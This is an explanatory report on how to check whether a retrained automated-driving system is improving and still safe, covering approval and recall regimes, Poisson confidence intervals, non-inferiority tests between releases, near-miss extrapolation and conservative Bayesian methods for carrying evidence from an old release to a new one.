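# Monitoring whether a learning automated-driving system is improving and still safe

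## Why one approval is not enough for a driving system that keeps changing

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, within stated conditions, while no human drives. The roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its engineers designed it for make up its operational design domain (ODD). A robotaxi's ODD might be the surface streets of one city at up to 45 miles an hour, without snow. Driver assistance differs from an ADS because a person must supervise it throughout, even when it steers and brakes for long stretches. Under UN Regulation No. 171, which governs driver assistance, only an ADS may let the driver disengage, because only an ADS can manage every situation reasonably expected in its ODD without the driver's help.

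### How the system learns

Much of an ADS consists of neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters learned from examples. Companies keep training these networks after the cars are on the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, does this. A program called the Critic searches the records of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the same events, trains the driving software on it, and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic checks the fixes. The new software goes to the cars only after the company's own safety review. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by August 2026 the fleet was supplying this cycle with data from millions of miles of driving a week.

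Cars receive driving software over the air as releases. Each release is a fixed version, with the same parameters in every vehicle that carries it. Researchers have also built systems that adjust their own parameters while driving. The survey *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists, for example, a lane-following network that adapts to new road conditions in real time. Deployed systems do not learn on the road in this way. According to a summary of a UN document by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, regulated safety systems undergo no incremental training in the field, and retraining produces a new version that must be validated and assessed again.

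This matters for measurement as well as for safety. If each car adjusted its own network, a fleet of 3,000 cars would soon be running 3,000 different versions, with very little evidence about each. With a fixed release, all the cars' miles count as evidence about one version. Retraining off the vehicle can still be fast. *AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which cloud computers continuously retrain a car's vision model on data from the road and send the new model back. The more often the model is replaced, the fewer miles each version accumulates.

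Retraining is also less targeted than an ordinary software repair. A programmer who corrects one rule can usually name the situations that the rule governs. Training on new examples changes many parameters at once, and some of them may affect behaviour in situations that nobody meant to change. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, conclude that fine-tuning a network respecifies its behaviour and makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. They are discussing general-purpose networks that a developer validates first and adapts to a task later, but the same reasoning applies to a driving network that is retrained repeatedly.

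In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two learned planners (the component that chooses the car's path) on recorded drives from seven groups of traffic scenes, one group after another, and ran the old and new versions through the same simulated scenes. One planner, PlanTF, passed 32 of 56 scenes before the updates. After full retraining, it passed 4 scenes that it had previously failed, and failed 19 that it had previously passed. A gentler method, which trains small add-on modules and replays stored examples from earlier groups, gained 5 scenes and lost 9. Each lost scene is a regression, meaning a situation that the old release handled and the new one does not. In the main set of experiments, no update method measurably improved on the original planner's simulated driving. These were research planners, and training on all the groups together recovered much of the loss,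 so the counts don't estimate how often a commercial release goes wrong. They are still evidence against assuming that more data always improves a planner's driving.

### Approval, self-certification and recall

Governments check new vehicles in two main ways. Under type approval, which Europe uses, a manufacturer submits evidence about a type of vehicle and can sell it only after an authority approves it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles, but it has run its own compliance tests since 1968.

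Type approval and self-certification both have drawbacks. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that type approval forces lawmakers to write rules before a technology can enter the market, and requires regulators to understand the technology well enough not to block it by accident. Self-certification brings safety improvements to market sooner, but a manufacturer can only certify against standards that exist, and the American ones mostly concern the vehicle rather than the driving. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was still developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

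The American system relies on recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the owners and provide a remedy. NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026) covers these duties in two chapters. A defect in the code leads to a software recall, even if every car receives the fix overnight without a garage visit. A recall starts from a known defect. It records that the old release was unsafe in some respect, but it does not show that the repaired release is safer overall.

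Type approval has its own provision for later changes. UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates and the systems by which manufacturers manage them. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), guidance from the UN forum that writes vehicle rules, recommends that updates to AI functions not "significantly modify" certified functions unless certification resumes. A lot hangs on "significantly". With a retrained network, the manufacturer learns how far behaviour has shifted only by testing it, so whether a new examination is necessary depends on something close to a new examination. (The draft UN Regulation No. 185, which the United Nations (2026) circulated to governments in July, would join approval to monitoring afterwards.)

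Whichever system applies, the judgement before sale rests on evidence about one release, in one ODD, on the streets as they were during testing. The release changes most often. The streets also change, and Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, mention new mobility devices and new ways for road users to interact, which can produce untested scenarios. The company may extend the ODD to freeways or another city. Waymo states in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it repeats its original readiness analysis before safety-relevant software updates, new operating areas and new vehicle platforms. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, add that society's view of tolerable risk can change, so a safety argument may stop being valid even if the car stays the same.

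Fleet size is easier to overlook because it does not change the risk per mile. Suppose a release causes one serious injury per 50 million miles. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a year will seriously injure someone about once a decade. At 500 million miles a year, the same software will seriously injure about ten people a year. Waymo's driverless total grew from "well over 100 million" miles in December 2025 to more than 200 million in August 2026. EU lawmakers have taken the number of vehicles into account in approval rules. In an amendment on EUR-Lex, they held that automated valet parking needed additional safety requirements before vehicles with it could be approved in unlimited numbers.

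The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term "assurance renewal" for determining whether an earlier safety claim still applies to a system after it changes. It found little direct evidence so far that this can be done automatically for continuously updated systems.

### Improving, no worse, or safe enough

People who ask whether a new release is "safe" may want to know whether the system is improving over time, whether this release is at least as safe as the one it replaces, or whether it is safe enough to be on the road. These questions can have different answers. Suppose we knew the true crash rates of two invented systems on streets where careful human drivers would have 2.0 injury crashes per million miles.

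| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles, first release | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Second release | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Third release | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Better than at the start? | Yes | Yes |
| Third release at least as safe as the second? | Yes | No |
| Safer than the human benchmark? | No | Yes |

System A has improved steadily, but its cars are still more dangerous than the drivers they replace. System B's third release is 40% worse than the second, but its crash rate is still about a third of the human rate. Whether to withdraw that release depends on whether each release must be better than the last or only safer than human drivers.

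Safety engineers have a standard for comparing a new system with its predecessor, called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). The name implies that parity is enough, but Op den Camp and de Gelder describe it as requiring a new system to exceed existing or previous ones. This stricter reading is awkward for software, because a release that only fixes a door sensor could never pass. On either reading, System A's third release would pass and System B's would fail. Because the comparison is global, a release can pass despite regressions in some situations if gains elsewhere outweigh them.

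Positive risk balance compares the system with human drivers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that, to meet this criterion, switching on the ADS must reduce risk on average, with risk measured by the frequency of injuries and deaths. But an average can hide specific dangerous behaviours. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) considers remotely driven cars that brake suddenly whenever the connection drops. It argues that public acceptance or approval would become very doubtful if such behaviour systematically led to unavoidable accidents in normal traffic. This objection would apply even if the fleet reduced risk on average.

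The legal standard in Europe is the absence of unreasonable risk. UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane keeping, and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles both define a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Nolte and colleagues class this as a relative notion of safety because it tolerates some residual risk. It still serves as a test of "safe enough" because it stays the same when the software changes. It is also more demanding than a comparison with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. However, crash statistics do not separate competent and careful drivers from the rest. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one attempt to quantify the standard, in which expert assessors rate people's driving, but the proof of concept covers only keeping a distance from other vehicles on a highway.

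### Estimating the rate of a rare event

The crash rates in the table were known, but in practice someone has to estimate them by dividing the number of events by the exposure. Exposure is the amount of driving in which the event could have happened. It can be measured in miles, hours, or encounters of a certain kind, such as passing a stopped school bus.

The usual model for rare events is the Poisson distribution. If events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the expected number over an exposure T is μ = λT, and the probability of seeing exactly k events is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. For zero events, this reduces to e^(−μ).

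*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses illustrative figures for manual driving in conditions suited to a traffic-jam system: 10 deaths, 140 severe injuries and 750 slight injuries in a billion hours. If 1,000 automated cars each drove ten hours a day for a year, they would drive 3.65 million hours. If they were exactly as dangerous as those human drivers, and each casualty were a separate event, the expected number of deaths would be 0.0365 and the chance of a year without any would be 96%. If the cars were three times as deadly, the chance would still be 90%. A year without deaths is therefore almost no evidence of whether the cars are as safe as human drivers. Slight injuries are more informative, because at the human rate the expected number is 2.7 and the chance of a year with none is only about 6%.

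An estimated crash rate needs a measure of its uncertainty, usually a 95% confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. Suppose a release has 4 injury crashes in 5 million miles. The estimated rate is 0.8 per million, well under the benchmark of 2.0 in the table, but the exact Poisson interval is 0.22 to 2.05, which just includes the benchmark. With 40 crashes in 50 million miles, the estimate is the same and the interval narrows to 0.57 to 1.09. That is enough to show that the release has a lower rate than the human benchmark, but not to show whether it differs from a previous release with a rate of 0.7.

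The model assumes a constant crash rate, but the rate can change with each release of the system. A crash count that spans five releases estimates their average rate, weighted by the miles each one drove, and that average can look good even if one release is bad. Splitting the count by release removes that problem but leaves each release with fewer crashes and a wider interval, which is why comparing two releases takes so many miles.

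### Measures that come before the crash

One way around the shortage is to count more frequent events, such as near misses, hard braking and traffic-rule violations. These are leading measures, which may reveal a danger earlier than crashes do. Crashes are a lagging measure because they reveal a danger only after it has caused damage. A safety performance indicator (SPI) sets a threshold for a measure, such as a maximum number of close passes to cyclists per 100,000 miles. The threshold belongs to a claim in the safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a violated SPI can signal that this argument needs updating to prevent unreasonable risk from emerging.

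All of this assumes that crashes rise and fall with the leading measure, but an update can change that relationship. A release that brakes harder might halve its near misses with pedestrians while more cars run into it from behind. Li and colleagues found a similar divergence in their simulations. They used a popular measure that is easy to compute, how far a planner's proposed path strays from the one an expert driver took. The updated PlanTF beat the original on that measure in 6 of 12 runs, but scored worse in all 12 when it had to drive the simulated car.

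The source of the measurements also matters. Waymo built its Critic to catch unsafe and unlawful driving on the road and in simulation, and warns that without a discerning Critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo also says that the Critic, the simulator and the driving software all derive from the same underlying model. If that model misinterprets a kind of scene, the driving software could make a mistake and the Critic could miss it. Collision reports come late, but they do not depend on the model interpreting the scene correctly.

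## How many miles it takes to compare two software releases

Collision reports come late, and how late depends on how many miles a comparison needs. In the best-known calculation, *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel before their record could show that they were safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock worked at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. At the time, Google's test fleet, later Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

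### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

The shortest possible test is one in which nobody dies. If a fleet's true death rate is λ per mile, the Poisson model gives it a probability of e^(−λn) of driving n miles without a death. Suppose we want to conclude with confidence C that the rate is below λ. Then n must be large enough that a fleet with a rate of λ would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

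n = −ln(1 − C) / λ

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for individual components, which would reduce the distance to 64 million miles.

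Even 275 million miles is optimistic, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. To have an 80% chance, the fleet would need to be about 13 times safer than human drivers.

If deaths do occur, the fleet has to drive much further. Kalra and Paddock considered a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate. The test should have at most a 5% chance of declaring a fleet safer when it is no better than human drivers. It should also have an 80% chance of recognising the real improvement, which statisticians call 80% power. With λ₀ for the human rate and λ₁ for the fleet's, the distance is:

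n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.84) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The values 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% error and 80% power. The result is about 11 billion miles, during which the fleet would kill about 99 people. Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles, but at that distance the power is only 50%, so the test would miss the improvement half the time. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. More common events require far fewer miles. Detecting a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

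Fleets have since grown enough to make some of these distances practical. In October 2025, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reported that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. In June 2026, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quoted the company as driving more than four million a week. That October, El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported 50 million miles a quarter, which is roughly the same pace. At 200 million miles a year, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months and the 161 million for injuries in under ten months. The 11 billion miles for deaths would still take more than 50 years.

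But no single release drives all those miles. Kalra and Paddock warned that developers would improve the cars during a long test, which could increase the miles required because the technology would have changed. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) likewise expect the RAND method's assumption of a constant event rate to fail when developers keep changing the learned parts of the system.

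### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Comparing two releases is harder than comparing a fleet with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock could treat the human crash rate as known, but the old release's crash rate is an estimate from a limited number of crashes, so both releases' rates are uncertain.

Finding no statistically significant difference between two releases does not show that they are equally safe. Suppose the old release had 10 crashes in 10 million miles and the new one had 15 in the same distance. If the two were equally safe, the new release would have 15 or more of the 25 crashes about 21% of the time, so the difference is not significant. But the new release's observed crash rate is 50% higher, and the upper 95% confidence limit on the ratio of the new rate to the old is about 2.9. The data are compatible with the new release being anything from slightly safer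 to nearly three times as dangerous.

With this method, a bad release is also more likely to pass the fewer miles a company drives, because a significant difference is harder to find with less data. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, measured the effect in simulations of machine-learning updates in general. They divided the test examples into 32 categories. The new model was better than the old one in 31 of them, but in the other its decline slightly exceeded the permitted limit. A rule that released any model without significant evidence of harm released this one in 99.7% of trials. A non-inferiority test, designed to release such a model at most 5% of the time, released it in 2.6%. A decline so close to the limit is very hard to detect, but a company updating a system that already works well has to look for small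 declines.

### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test presumes that the new release is unacceptably worse than the old one until the data show otherwise. Before seeing the results, the company or regulator chooses a margin M, the lowest ratio of the new crash rate to the old that it would find unacceptable. A margin of 1.25 means that the new rate must be less than 25% above the old one. The new release passes only if the upper confidence limit on the ratio is below M. In the example above, the limit was 2.9, so the release would fail.

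The number of crashes required follows from the uncertainty in the ratio. If each release has about E crashes over the same distance, the logarithm of the observed ratio has a standard error of about √(1/E + 1/E), or √(2/E). We want a 5% risk of passing a release that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as safe as the old one. For that, ln M must equal 1.645 + 0.84 standard errors, which gives:

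E = 2(1.645 + 0.84)² / (ln M)²

The table applies this to a type of crash that happens once per million miles.

| Margin | Crashes per release | Weeks per release at 2 million miles a week | Weeks per release at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1,360 | 680 | 340 |
| 1.25 | 248 | 124 | 62 |
| 1.50 | 75 | 38 | 19 |
| 2.00 | 26 | 13 | 6.5 |

A margin of 1.25 would require more than two years of driving on each release at Waymo's October 2025 pace, and 14 months at its 2026 pace. If a company replaced its software every six weeks while driving 4 million miles a week, each release would have about 24 of these crashes. That is not quite enough to rule out a doubling of the crash rate, which is a margin of 2.

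Serious crashes are much rarer than one per million miles. Waymo puts its rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries at 0.01 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year would take more than a century to record 248 such crashes, and about 13 years to record even the 26 needed for a margin of 2.

The non-inferiority test needs fewer crashes if the new release is really better. When the new release is 20% safer than the old one, about 70 crashes on the old release and 56 on the new are enough to pass the test with a margin of 1.25. Kalra and Paddock mentioned this advantage when they suggested a non-inferiority test for comparisons with human drivers. Proving that the same release is an improvement, rather than no worse by the margin, would take about 280 crashes on the old release and 224 on the new. A company can therefore often show that a good release is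 acceptable long before it can show that the system is improving.

These calculations assume that both releases drive in the same conditions. If the new release replaces the old one in November, it will drive in more rain and darkness, and the company may also have expanded service to freeways. Running both releases at once on similar trips removes most of this problem, but each then gets only half of the fleet's miles.

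An overall test can also miss a regression in one kind of situation, so Zhang and colleagues require a new model to pass in every category. For driving, the categories might be cyclists, school buses and freeway merges. This requirement does not increase the risk of releasing a harmful model, but it makes a good model more likely to fail by chance. In a test on a public dataset of digits, their procedure kept the old model in every run because there was too little data to approve a new one. A driving company that followed the same rule for rare situations might never update its software, even to fix a known danger.

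### Small losses over many releases

A system can pass every comparison and still get worse over time. If ten releases in a row each have a crash rate 5% higher than the one before, the final rate is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times the original. With 248 crashes on the old release and a margin of 1.25, each of these releases would have about a 63% chance of passing. Ten increases of 25%, the most the margin allows, would multiply the crash rate by 9.3, but each of those releases would have only a 5% chance of passing.

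Each accepted release becomes the standard for the next, so the test never counts losses from earlier releases. GAMAB also compares a system with its predecessor, so it has the same weakness if a company applies it with a tolerance.

A comparison with a fixed reference, such as the first approved release or the human benchmark, can reveal the accumulated increase and needs much less data. Detecting a single 5% increase with 80% power takes about 5,000 crashes on the old release, while detecting the accumulated 63% increase takes about 42 on the first release and 68 on the tenth. But the first release may have driven in fewer cities and in different traffic, so its record has to be adjusted for a fair comparison.

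A company could instead choose a smaller margin for each release. To keep the total increase over ten releases below 25%, each margin would have to be about 1.02, which would require roughly 25,000 crashes per release. No company could collect data on that many crashes, and having that many would be unacceptable.

### Counting milder events

Milder events accumulate much faster. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, and near misses are more common still. If each car had one near miss every 1,000 miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would record 248 in less than half a day.

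As with any leading measure, an update can change the relationship between near misses and crashes. The crash rate is the near-miss rate multiplied by the probability that a near miss becomes a crash. Suppose the old release has 1,000 near misses per million miles and 1 in 1,000 becomes a crash, which makes one crash per million miles. If the new release has 500 near misses per million miles but 1 in 300 becomes a crash, its crash rate is 67% higher even though its near-miss rate has halved.

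Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe a more detailed version from ISO 21448, an international standard for the safety of driving functions that rely on sensors and complex software. It multiplies the rate of a hazardous behaviour, such as braking for no reason, by the probabilities that the circumstances are dangerous (for example, another car is close behind), that nobody can prevent the outcome, and that the resulting harm is severe. Betschinske and colleagues cite a warning by Putze and others that these probabilities can depend on the system. A continuously driving system influences which situations it gets into, so a new release can change the probabilities as well as the rate of the behaviour.

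For example, a release might look better on near misses because it drives more cautiously in car parks, where most of them happen, even though it misjudges a few more gaps on fast roads. Another release might react faster and so pass closer to parked cars without adding danger, but its near-miss count would make it look worse.

Minor crashes have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because they are at least real collisions. Minor-crash counts are enough to compare severe crashes between releases only if the share of crashes that are severe stays the same. Letting the fleet drive on freeways would probably change that share even if the software did not change.

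### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Counting near misses gives the same weight to a very close call and a milder one. Researchers can use more of the information by measuring how close each event came to a collision. One common measure is time-to-collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car that is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time-to-collision of two seconds.

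*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that near misses below a threshold do not by themselves give the likelihood of a crash. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, can be used to estimate it. In the procedure described in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026), the analyst reverses the sign of time-to-collision so that larger values are more dangerous, keeps only the events beyond a threshold, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them. The analyst then extends the fitted curve to a time-to-collision of zero, which is a crash. The probability beyond that point is the estimated crash risk, and scaling it up from the hours of observation to a year gives a predicted number of crashes.

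For an event that has already crossed the threshold, the curve gives the probability of going at least a further y seconds towards a collision:

P = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how widely the events are spread, and ξ describes how quickly the curve falls at the extreme. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds and σ is 0.25. If ξ is −0.1, about 11% of the near misses have a time-to-collision below one second, and about 1 in 9,500 is a crash. If ξ is +0.1, about 16% are below one second, and about 1 in 110 is a crash. The two curves look similar where most of the data lie, but their crash estimates differ by a factor of 87.

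According to Betschinske and colleagues, Åsljung and others used the method to predict collision rates from records of everyday driving. The predictions were consistent with traffic statistics and required far less driving than a conventional test. But they depended heavily on which measure of closeness the researchers chose, and there are still no established criteria for choosing one.

More recent studies have used data from automated vehicles. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes work by Anis and others, who computed time-to-collision from the vehicles' perception data and estimated crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They estimated the risk on particular roads over short periods. To compare two releases, a company would have to fit a separate curve for each and show that the difference was larger than the uncertainty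 in both extrapolations.

The extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible when a car brakes late, because a longer delay can turn a near miss into a crash. It is much less plausible when the car fails to recognise an object. If a retrained network no longer detects a particular kind of trailer when it is parked across a lane, the car still brakes normally for everything else. The distribution of near misses therefore barely changes, and the first sign of the problem may be a collision at full speed. If the company calculates time-to-collision from the car's own perception, it may not record the near misses with that trailer.

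Analysts can check the extrapolation for minor crashes by comparing the predicted number with the actual one. The same check for severe crashes requires data on those crashes, and analysts extrapolate because that data is scarce. A good match on earlier releases is some reassurance, but it provides little evidence about a new kind of failure.

### Reducing the mileage

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the driving needed to validate driver assistance and automated driving, including extreme value methods. They found that all ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace road testing. Their review mainly covers approval before sale, but several of the ideas also apply to updates.

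One way to reduce the miles needed is to test components separately. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's methods, gives the example of a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that the whole system misses a pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as much data.

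The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If they tended to miss the same pedestrians, the system's failure rate could be as high as 2 in 1,000, about 180 times the estimate. Retraining could cause this, for example if engineers trained the camera and lidar (laser scanner) networks on examples with the same labelling errors. A company would therefore have to test again after an update for shared failures, which are much rarer than failures of one sensor.

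Testers could also drive where problems are most likely and then correct for the unusual choice of roads, a method called importance sampling. If a junction type makes up 1% of normal driving but 20% of the test, each failure there counts for a twentieth as much in the final estimate. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that combines this correction with road tests. A major difficulty is describing a route in enough detail to calculate the right weights. Also, the roads that are hardest for the old release may not be the hardest for the new one.

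Running both releases through identical simulated scenes can reduce random variation, and Bayesian methods can use evidence from before the test. How much the earlier evidence helps depends on its strength. Zhao and colleagues calculated that the 275 million miles needed without a death fell to 69 million for someone already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, but rose to 476 million for someone only 10% confident.

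Sequential tests make better use of crash data as it comes in. A conventional test fixes the distance in advance. If the company extends it after a disappointing result, a bad release gets another chance to pass by luck. In the best-known sequential test, developed by Abraham Wald, the analyst repeatedly calculates how much better one crash rate explains the data than another, and stops when the evidence for either is strong enough. Betschinske and colleagues consider this freedom to stop the main advantage. The test does little to shorten the minimum distance. With a 1% risk of passing an unsafe system, it could require a shorter minimum distance than the ordinary failure-free test only if it rejected roughly 92% of the systems it was meant to pass.

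Early stopping is most useful for catching large regressions. At one crash per million miles and 4 million miles a week, an unchanged release averages four crashes a week. A release with ten times the crash rate would have about 40 in its first week. One with twice the rate would have about eight. An unchanged release would have eight or more in about one week out of 20, so the company would need a few more weeks to be sure. A release with a 5% higher rate would average 4.2 crashes a week, which is too close to four to detect early.

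## Carrying evidence over from the old version to the new one

A new release starts with no miles driven, but it usually shares most of its design with a release that has driven millions. If the old version, A, drove safely and its engineers believe that the new version, B, is at least as safe, some of A's record should count as evidence that B is safe, but it is hard to decide how much.

Safety engineers call a record of good operation "proven-in-use" evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts it only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*. Under that rule, a retrained network cannot rely on the record of its earlier version. Chambers (2025) likewise argues in *Autonomous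 Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, that changing a line of code or one parameter of a neural network invalidates any claim based on past hours of operation. The post gives the example of a single faulty firewall rule at the internet company Cloudflare that took down a large part of the web in July 2019.

Salako and colleagues consider the rule too severe. A small change can make a system far less reliable but rarely does, so A's record is still relevant to B, only less so. Regulators already reason this way informally. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before, which is the idea behind GAMAB. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When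 a Software-based System Is Replaced*, found that nobody had worked out formally what an assessor can conclude from believing that the new system is no worse than the old one. They called this belief the "not worse than the existing system" assumption. GAMAB requires the new system to be no worse, whereas they treat "no worse" as something the assessor already believes, with a stated degree of confidence, and calculate what follows from it.

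### Reporting the worst case

Their calculation is Bayesian. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every failure rate the system might have. Evidence from driving then shifts probability towards the rates that explain it best, producing the posterior. When failures are very rare, the posterior depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete prior. An engineer may be able to defend "I am 90% confident that we met our safety goal", but not an exact probability for every possible failure rate.

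In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor writes down only statements they can defend, calculates the posterior for every prior consistent with those statements, and reports the worst one.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this to driverless cars. Let x be a car's probability of causing a death in any one mile. The developers aimed for a very low value, ε, and are confident to degree θ that they achieved it, so P(x ≤ ε) = θ. The model treats each mile as an independent trial, so the probability of n miles without a death is (1 − x)^n. The assessor wants to claim that x is no higher than p, a less demanding target than ε.

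Of all the priors that fit, the worst puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The good car is then as dangerous as the goal allows, and the bad car is only just too dangerous, so clean driving does as little as possible to tell them apart. A much more dangerous car would be easier to rule out, because it would soon kill someone. The reported confidence is:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

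Suppose p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε is a hundredth of that, and θ is 0.9. The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1. A good car has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a bad one has a 47% chance, so driving that far without a death roughly doubles the odds to 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. The strong prior therefore reduces Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million.

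Littlewood and colleagues used the same approach to show that using A's failure-rate distribution as the prior for B can be too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. The choice seems cautious because it gives B no credit for improvement. In one of their examples, A's expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000 each time it has to act. If B then acts 100,000 times without failing, using A's distribution gives B an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, but the true worst case is 26 in a million. A's distribution includes the possibility that B is terrible, which so many tests would almost certainly have revealed. But if A was terrible, B may have improved just enough to be mediocre, and a mediocre system can pass the tests.

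### Combining the records of two versions

With two versions, the assessor needs a joint prior F over pairs of failure probabilities, x for A and y for B. Three statements limit which priors are allowed:

P(x ≤ ε) = θ

P(y ≤ ε) = θ

P(y ≤ x) = φ

The last one is the "no worse" assumption, held with confidence φ. After n miles by A and m miles by B, all without a failure, the reported confidence that B meets the target is:

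C = the lowest value, over all allowed F, of ∫_(y ≤ p) (1 − x)^n (1 − y)^m dF / ∫ (1 − x)^n (1 − y)^m dF

Both integrals weight each pair of failure probabilities by its prior probability and by the chance that it would produce the two clean records. The numerator includes only the pairs in which B meets the target. The ratio is therefore the posterior probability that B meets the target, and the assessor searches for the prior that makes it smallest.

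Zhao and colleagues solved a version without the second statement, so that everything the assessor believes about B comes from comparing it with A. If φ is at most 1 − θ, the reported confidence is zero. Otherwise, the worst prior consists of three possibilities, which the table shows for θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.99.

| Possibility | Prior probability | Chance that A drives 69 million miles without a death | Chance that A drives 20 billion miles without a death |
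|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both exactly meet the goal, ε | 89% | 99% | 11% |
| A and B both just miss the target, p | 10% | 47% | Almost 0 |
| A is almost perfect, but B just misses the target | 1% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The old version's miles without incident make it less likely that both versions miss the safety target. But only the new version's own driving can provide evidence against the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is inadequate.

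If φ = 1, there is no such doubt. The formula then depends only on the total n + m, so every mile that A drove counts in full for B. If φ is even slightly below 1, the doubt remains however far A has driven. After 69 million clean miles by A, a φ of 0.99 leaves B needing 19 million miles of its own for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. With a φ of 0.8 it needs about 177 million, which Zhao and colleagues give as around 170 million. Their formula gives these requirements for other distances:

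| Miles by A without a death | Miles B needs if φ = 1 | If φ = 0.99 | If φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 million | 177 million |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 167 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 0 | 258 million |
| 20 billion | 0 | 59 million | 359 million |

In the two right-hand columns, the distance B must drive first falls and then rises as A drives more miles without a death. A car that exactly met the goal would cause about two deaths in 20 billion miles, so a clean record over that distance suggests that A is much safer than the goal. Under the worst prior, A is that safe only when B misses the target, so A's record becomes evidence against B. Once this effect dominates, each extra billion miles by A adds about 10 million miles to the distance B must drive.

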